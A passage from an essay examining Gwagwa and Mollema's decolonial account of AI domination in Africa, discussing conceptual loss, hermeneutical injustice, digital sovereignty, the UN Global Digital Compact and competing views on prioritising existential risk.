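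The nurse also knows what *kufungisisa* means, so the case doesn't fit accounts that define disruption as uncertainty about how to apply a concept. In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) reject those accounts and define disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts. The clinic meets that definition because using the word no longer gets anyone treated, even though everyone in the room understands it.

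### Does anyone dominate the clinic?

Gwagwa and Mollema classify only control over design as a violation, meaning a deliberate restriction. They classify dependence and the loss of concepts as vitiations, or accidental restrictions, which do not count as domination on Pettit's account.

This objection can be answered in the case of dependence, because the company can raise the price or withdraw the chatbot no matter how the dependence arose. It is harder to answer in the case of lost concepts, because the company's managers may never have heard of *kufungisisa*, let alone have any power over it.

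Dorothea Gädeke, one of Gwagwa's supervisors, has a theory of domination that might help. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), she argues that a mugger in a park has power over the victim for a few minutes but does not dominate them, because the law and other people are on the victim's side, whereas a husband in a patriarchal society does dominate his wife, because courts, employers and neighbours uphold his authority. On her account, domination depends on a social structure that many people maintain, though most of them never dominate anyone.

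The clinic fits this account better than Pettit's. The ministry, foreign donors, medical schools and the company all treat English diagnoses as the ones that count. Together they give Tendai less standing than the software, though none of them set out to. But a structural account has to show more than a shrinking vocabulary. It has to show that the structure leaves Shona speakers at the mercy of others, as the clinic's need for medicines does. The trainee's ignorance of a word isn't enough to show this, because English doctors stopped diagnosing an excess of black bile without anyone dominating them.

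### Is it Fricker's injustice?

The office worker in Fricker's example had no word for what her boss was doing. Tendai, the nurse and the neighbours do have the word they need, but the people who built the chatbot don't use it.

Two American philosophers described this kind of case in 2012. Gaile Pohlhaus wrote about "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which people in dominant positions refuse to learn the concepts that others have developed from their own experience. Kristie Dotson described a closely related wrong, "contributory injustice", in which someone keeps using a biased set of concepts although alternatives are available, and so prevents people from contributing what they know.

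Their description puts the burden on the company, whose engineers need to learn a concept that Shona speakers already have. The engineers would have little excuse for not knowing it, because the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has listed *kufungisisa* since 2013. In Zimbabwe, the Friendship Bench programme trains lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, to counsel people who are "thinking too much". A trial with 573 patients in Harare, published in 2016, found that the programme reduced their symptoms. A current chatbot can probably explain the word if asked, so the complaint would be about how it responds to users who don't ask about it.

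Gwagwa and Mollema can reply that Fricker's definition concerns what is missing from collective understanding, which here includes the company's. Fricker has since acknowledged that a group can understand its own experience perfectly well but be unable to make it intelligible to others. The original kind of hermeneutical injustice would follow only if the trainee's generation lost the word altogether. The 2024 paper uses one name for both kinds, although the failure to be understood by others may well be happening now and the loss of the word is a prediction.

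### How good is the evidence?

Gwagwa and Mollema say that case studies of AI in the global South would strengthen their argument. The closest evidence so far is about language and style.

David Adelani and colleagues published the benchmark *IrokoBench* in 2025. It contains maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which translators put into 17 African languages, including Shona. The researchers tested 16 language models, which did much worse in these languages than in English or French. The best open model reached only 63% of the performance of GPT-4o, the best commercial model. All these models are now out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

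Some of the models did better when a machine first translated the questions into English. This supports the claim that speakers are at a disadvantage when they use Shona, because it gives them a reason to switch to English. It doesn't show that anyone lost a concept. The questions came from English-language tests, so a model could answer all of them in Shona without using a concept that English lacks.

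In an experiment published in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write short texts on subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indians more often had to edit what they accepted, and their efficiency improved less. The suggestions also moved the Indians' writing towards American styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they described it.

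This controlled experiment is good evidence that the AI caused the change. But the participants wrote briefly and in English, and accepting a suggested ending to a sentence about Diwali doesn't mean they forgot what Diwali is. The researchers measured texts, so they can't tell whether anyone thought differently once the suggestions stopped. The study also doesn't show whether Shona speakers would respond in the same way.

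In *Technological Hegemony in the Global South*, Nicholas and Mutemwa (2026) already write of "epistemicide", the killing of a system of knowledge. Neither study comes close to showing epistemicide, though chatbots have been popular for only about four years and concepts usually take generations to disappear.

People have kept some concepts despite much harsher consequences for using them. The University of Cape Town piece points out that colonial powers dismissed African beliefs about spirits as superstition, which also helped to discredit local resistance. In what is now Zimbabwe, an 1899 act made it a crime to accuse someone of witchcraft. Many people continued to believe in witchcraft, and in 2006 a new criminal code made it an offence to harm others through practices associated with it.

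### African unity

In the abstract of the dissertation, Gwagwa writes that Africans have long used the idea of unity against foreign power. He argues that AI challenges traditional ideas of unity in African moral thinking, while the United States, China, Russia and the EU compete for digital dominance at Africa's expense. Some leaders misuse the idea, but he thinks unity can free people if Africans rethink it as non-domination, in a form that balances communal and individual values.

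Gwagwa presents this as filling a gap, since African philosophers have written less about unity than about Ubuntu. There is no such gap outside philosophy. Fagbayibo (2022) observes in *Book Review of Grilli M and Gerits F. Visions of African Unity* that few subjects concerning Africa have attracted more attention than African unity. The reviewed book examines the cultural and political ideas behind the Organisation of African Unity, which African states founded in 1963 and later turned into the African Union.

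That organisation's history shows how leaders could misuse the concept. Its charter barred members from interfering in each other's internal affairs, which protected new states from their neighbours. The rule also helped shield Idi Amin, who chaired the organisation in 1975 while his government was killing Ugandans. This looks like what the ESDiT book calls a misalignment, because an idea meant to serve African freedom was protecting a ruler who took freedom from his own people. AI could worsen the misalignment if a government buys foreign surveillance software and then accuses the people it watches of dividing the nation.

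If unity means non-domination in Pettit's sense, a common African position on AI must make it harder for foreign firms and states to impose their will on African countries, and it must let African citizens contest what their leaders agree to. Fifty-five governments bargaining together might get much better terms from the chatbot company than Zimbabwe could alone. But if they bargained in secret, Tendai and the nurse would have no more control over the clinic's software than before.

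## What remedies does he propose, and how do other decolonial thinkers differ?

African governments often say they want "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the data, networks and software their countries depend on. In their 2023 essay, Gwagwa and Townsend share this goal but distrust many of the leaders who proclaim it. In June 2021 Senegal opened a Chinese-built data centre, and President Macky Sall told his government to move all its data there from foreign servers. Gwagwa and Townsend argue that the government called this sovereignty but that it really strengthened China's economic interests in the country. They also worry about Zimbabwe and Angola, where governments facing strong opposition have obvious uses for Chinese surveillance systems.

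They propose a relational idea of self-determination instead, drawing on the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. In her view, a people governs itself when others don't dominate it, and that takes shared institutions and continuing negotiation. She thought that defining sovereignty as being left alone made little sense for peoples who constantly affect one another. Under that definition, a country is sovereign once it owns its servers and keeps its data at home. The Senegalese data centre could still fail Young's test if a foreign supplier can withhold repairs, or if officials can search citizens' files without answering to anyone.

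The essay ends by proposing that African states adapt constitutional rights to digital life, deal with the EU and the United States jointly through the African Union, fit shared principles to local conditions, and open rule-making to companies and civil society. Joint action has been slow. Nine years after the African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, Gwagwa and Townsend counted only fourteen of the fifteen ratifications it needed. The convention took effect in June 2023.

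The advice about the EU is surprising given Gwagwa's later work. In 2023 he and Townsend called the EU's data protection and AI proposals "ethically desirable and normatively justified", and wanted European help in reducing Chinese and Russian influence. A year later he described the EU's approach as an unwelcome imposition. The two views are compatible, since a powerful outsider can impose a good rule, but they leave an African negotiator unsure whether to treat the EU as an ally.

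### Two principles for the UN

In the 2024 paper, Gwagwa and Mollema look to the United Nations, where small countries can pool their bargaining power. They propose two principles for the Global Digital Compact.

The first remedy is "recognitive consensus on key substantive benefits and harms". Governments would agree on the possible benefits and harms of AI, and harms that matter to people in Harare would count alongside those that matter to people in Washington. The agreement should be broad and leave out most details, so that no region's solution is imposed on the others. One of the paper's examples is group data rights, which Western law tends to overlook because it starts from the individual.

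The second is "procedural consensus on global coordination and essential standards". Governments would agree on an inclusive way of writing standards, which regions could then adjust. The institution in charge should be able to enforce them, or its members should at least commit to rebuking those who break them.

Recognition has to come first because people can't write a standard for a harm they haven't noticed. Suppose a committee designing safety tests for medical chatbots knows about wrong doses and leaked records, so it tests for those. A chatbot could pass every test and still turn *kufungisisa* into "anxiety", as in the invented clinic. A Zimbabwean delegate who joined after the list of harms was final could only argue about how to measure the harms already on it.

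The order of the principles is less clear-cut than the paper suggests, though, because some of the second has to be in place before the first can work. Before governments can recognise anything together, someone has to decide who attends, who sets the agenda and what counts as agreement. Those are procedural questions, and a powerful state could win the argument at that stage.

Gwagwa and Mollema think the two principles together block all three forms of domination they describe. Regional standards would limit outside control over design because countries would not simply adopt foreign rules unchanged. Shared precautions would reduce dependence by giving African developers more freedom to build for local needs. Countries that help define the harms would no longer have to rely on foreign concepts to think about AI. The first claim is the most convincing. Regional standards don't fund data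 centres, so the clinic may still depend on its American supplier, and the nurse may still type "anxiety" to save time.

### Regulator or facilitator?

Cameron Kerry, an American technology policy specialist, argued that the UN should act "as a facilitator rather than a policymaker", since existing networks were already flexible. Gwagwa and Mollema instead want "binding or strongly steering" mechanisms, because the countries that benefit from present arrangements have little reason to follow voluntary ones. They argue that it is utopian to expect the benefits of recognition if recognition is optional.

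That is a good reason to want a regulator, but the one they propose is hard to picture. They say the UN's role would be limited and that the Compact should not replace the current system, in which companies and civil society help run the internet. They also think AI rules, once agreed, should be "judged according to legal validity and not subjected to normative inquiry". This may only mean that officials shouldn't reopen the moral argument every time they apply a rule. But on Pettit's theory people are free under a rule only if they can keep contesting it, so a binding UN standard would need a way for Zimbabweans to get it changed.

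The paper proposes two fallbacks if the consensus fails. One is to build local AI capability within regional rules and restrict what foreign systems may decide in areas such as medicine and credit. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, suggests this wouldn't be enough by itself, warning that skills programmes and AI strategies leave deeper power structures unchanged. An engineer who trains in Nairobi, for example, may spend a career adapting a model that a company in California can withdraw. The other fallback is to decolonise AI through regional projects and local resistance.

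### What governments agreed to

The final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* partly reflects the first principle. It calls for the "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in AI governance. It promises AI that preserves cultural and linguistic diversity, and support for data that communities generate themselves. It also commits governments to giving "individuals and groups" the ability, by 2030, to grant and withdraw consent to the use of their data. These commitments come close to the village meeting recommended in Ubuntu philosophy.

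But the Compact doesn't mention colonial history, and it lists neither cultural imposition nor epistemic injustice among the harms of AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *unpacking global digital compact* reports complaints that the text became vaguer with each revision as negotiators sought consensus. Gwagwa and Mollema had asked for breadth to protect local differences, but governments can also easily sign broad promises without intending to change anything.

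Kerry's view prevailed on the second principle. The Compact gives the UN a role in "shaping, enabling and supporting" AI governance. It leaves technical standards to the organisations that already write them and creates two bodies without regulatory power, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled their terms without a vote in August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Dialogue's task is "facilitating" discussion, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

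The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns count more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The Group of 77, the UN bloc of developing countries to which almost every African state belongs, made a joint statement with China. African organisations also took part in the preparations. The scientific panel, which has members "from every region" (Onmanorama, 2026), presented a preliminary report it had written in three months.

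A country gains less from a say in AI governance if it can't evaluate what others propose. One panel member, Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said in Geneva that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, according to Wang and Chen's (2026) Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Song added that China was helping to fill the gap. If so, African regulators may come to depend on one of the powers whose products they have to judge.

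Ayalew and colleagues read the Geneva statements as having little in common except a wish for universal access to AI. This is awkward for Gwagwa because access could mean cheap subscriptions to American or Chinese chatbots, which would make more clinics depend on companies they can't control, or it could mean computing power and models that Africans can run and alter themselves, which could free them from that dependence. The Compact mentions both applications and open models, and states can endorse "access" without saying which they mean.

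The first principle is therefore partly met on paper, mostly in the passages about diversity and group consent. The second has led to a forum that is open to every country but cannot set or enforce standards. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) outlines a stronger model, a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out. The next Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and a high-level review of the Compact will follow during the General Assembly session that opens that September.

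### Whose risks come first?

To agree on harms, governments also have to rank them. Many AI researchers put existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, at the top. Gwagwa and Mollema don't dismiss this risk, but they question ranking it first. They quote an earlier essay by Mollema, which argues that wealthy parties in the North use this framing to draw more investment into the digital economy while ignoring "actual suffering". They also criticise people who talk only about immediate harms such as disinformation, because they think both camps start from Western fears. They propose ranking risks by their probability and consequences, regardless of who fears them.

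This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't favour their side. We can't judge how likely extinction is from the fact that a rich investor profits from talk of it. Anyone who wants to give the risk lower priority has to argue about the risk itself, which the paper hardly does.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the opposing case from a Southern point of view in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Both lead authors have worked with the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers: poverty, worse wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, cultural subordination and mass death.

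Abungu and colleagues argue that the general dangers of AI are worse for countries with particular weaknesses. Countries that compete through cheap labour lose their advantage when a foreign company automates its call centre and brings the work home. A dictator who fears that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd could prefer to use machines. No one yet has a foolproof way to make advanced systems act on good values, and Abungu and colleagues think mass deaths in the South from a technology that mainly benefited the North would be especially unjust. A country can't protect itself by banning the software, since people can get around a block and the computers may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want Southern governments to form coalitions and press the leading companies now, while the systems are still in development.

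The evidence for the six dangers varies greatly. Governments already use AI for surveillance, whereas extinction is a forecast. The evidence on manipulation is weaker still. The claim that people in the South are easier to manipulate is based partly on a survey of trust in AI in Brazil, India, South Africa and China, although the paper excludes China from the global South.

Even so, Abungu and colleagues have the stronger argument in this dispute. Gwagwa objects to uncontrolled power, and a few companies risking everyone's lives without being accountable to them are a clear example of it. He could make existential risk a high priority for his own reasons, while still insisting that Africans help decide how much risk is acceptable. The two papers already agree about culture. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to entrench Western norms, and doubt that retraining a model on local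 data would remove its basic assumptions.

Governments may have other priorities. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reports that in the consultations before Geneva, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. The consultations drew more than 1,500 submissions.

### What would other decolonial thinkers change?

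Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac want to change how researchers work. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), they ask AI developers to examine the values in their technical choices, learn from the people they usually set out to teach, and build political communities with them. They discuss Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. In the invented clinic, engineers would sit with the nurse before designing anything. A company could start doing this without waiting for a treaty, but it could also stop whenever it liked, so the clinic would still depend on the goodwill of a firm like Google's DeepMind, where Mohamed and Isaac worked.

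The South African scholar Rachel Adams is less sure that AI can be fixed. *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?* (2021) examines the idea of AI itself and its links with colonial thinking about race and reason. Applying this approach to the clinic would mean asking why the health ministry considers a machine's judgement more "intelligent" than the nurse's. Adams also warns that reformers can adopt the language of decolonisation but drop its radical aims. Her warning is serious, but it gives the ministry little guidance on what to buy or forbid.

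Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, borrows the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. To disenclose AI is to abolish the barriers it creates or reinforces. These barriers are political, because a few firms and states hold the power; ecological, because AI consumes other people's minerals and energy; and epistemic, because Western knowledge is presented as universal. On this view, the clinic's problems include the mining behind the chatbot's hardware, and a better diagnostic menu would leave most of them unsolved.

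Jake Effoduh starts with African law. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, promises an "Africa-centric" and development-focused approach. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) finds that this strategy and initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria import foreign models with little adaptation to African legal traditions and ways of knowing, which Effoduh calls regulatory mimicry. Under Effoduh's alternative, "epistemic sovereignty", rules would be built from African philosophies such as Ubuntu and be accountable to communities.

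Resemblance alone doesn't prove mimicry, since African lawmakers may, as Taiwo would point out, examine a European rule and decide that it suits them. A better test is whether a rule's drafters can explain what problem it solves in Lagos or Rabat, and whether they changed it where local conditions differ. Effoduh's proposal is also closer to Gwagwa's than their different vocabulary might suggest, since both include Ubuntu, public participation and regional coordination. Effoduh would begin with African institutions, while Gwagwa and Mollema put the UN first.

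Gwagwa's diagnosis is decolonial, because he traces Africa's weak position to colonial rule and its treatment of African concepts, but his main remedy is to reform liberal governance. The 2024 paper relies on the UN, human rights and technical standards, and even invites the EU to contribute expertise. It uses Mollema's word "disenclosed" only in the second fallback, so it treats decolonising AI as the plan if diplomacy fails. The main remedy is not timid, though, because a UN body that could bind the United States and China would shift more power than most changes in research practice.

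### Who speaks for the village?

The first principle is hard to reconcile with Gwagwa's criticism of African leaders. It calls for a consensus of states, so the governments he accuses of misusing sovereignty would sign on behalf of the people they misuse it against. *Internet Shutdowns, Sovereignty, and the Postcolonial State in Africa* (2025) describes shutdowns in some countries as an effort to reassert sovereignty, amid disputes over who writes the rules for foreign platforms. A government could denounce digital domination in Geneva while cutting off its own citizens' phones. Ayalew and colleagues point out that the Group of 77 and China's statement at the Dialogue didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

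Gwagwa can reply that self-determination, as he and Townsend understand it, never gave governments unlimited power over their own citizens. This is why they want civil society involved and why the Compact paper insists on human rights. International commitments can also help citizens against their rulers. In 2020 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS held that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests in 2017. Under the Compact, states should refrain from shutdowns, but it isn't a treaty, so a Togolese protester couldn't enforce it in the same way.

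The reply shows what Gwagwa's remedy needs, but the Geneva meeting didn't provide it. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice there, and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. Each government could make a modest improvement by publishing its position in advance and answering its own citizens' objections, even if those objections didn't change the position.

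### Are his tools Western?

Gwagwa relies on human rights and on Pettit's republican theory. The two principles also resemble the American philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same rules for their own reasons. Some decolonial writers distrust these ideas. Walter Mignolo argues that the "human" in human rights was modelled on European man. Mollema's essay on disenclosure cites the historian Adom Getachew on the Eurocentrism of the UN's origins, but within the same year Mollema was asking the UN to regulate AI.

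One of the Compact paper's examples strengthens the objection. Gwagwa and Mollema present the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a model of global agreement, but when the UN adopted it in 1948, European powers still ruled most of Africa. It was therefore a poor consensus by their first principle. The 1993 Vienna conference on human rights, which they also cite, is a better precedent because independent African states took part.

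The best reply is that Gwagwa objects to imposition, not to Western ideas as such. He and Mollema say that Western values are "not wrong per se". Africans have made human rights their own. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, and Getachew shows how anticolonial leaders used the UN to turn self-determination into a right. Before the Geneva meeting, Research ICT Africa, Paradigm Initiative and the Media Foundation for West Africa joined a submission in which the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for an agenda grounded in human rights law. Mignolo might answer that such groups have learned to use the language of international institutions. But telling them that their demand isn't really African comes close to testimonial injustice.
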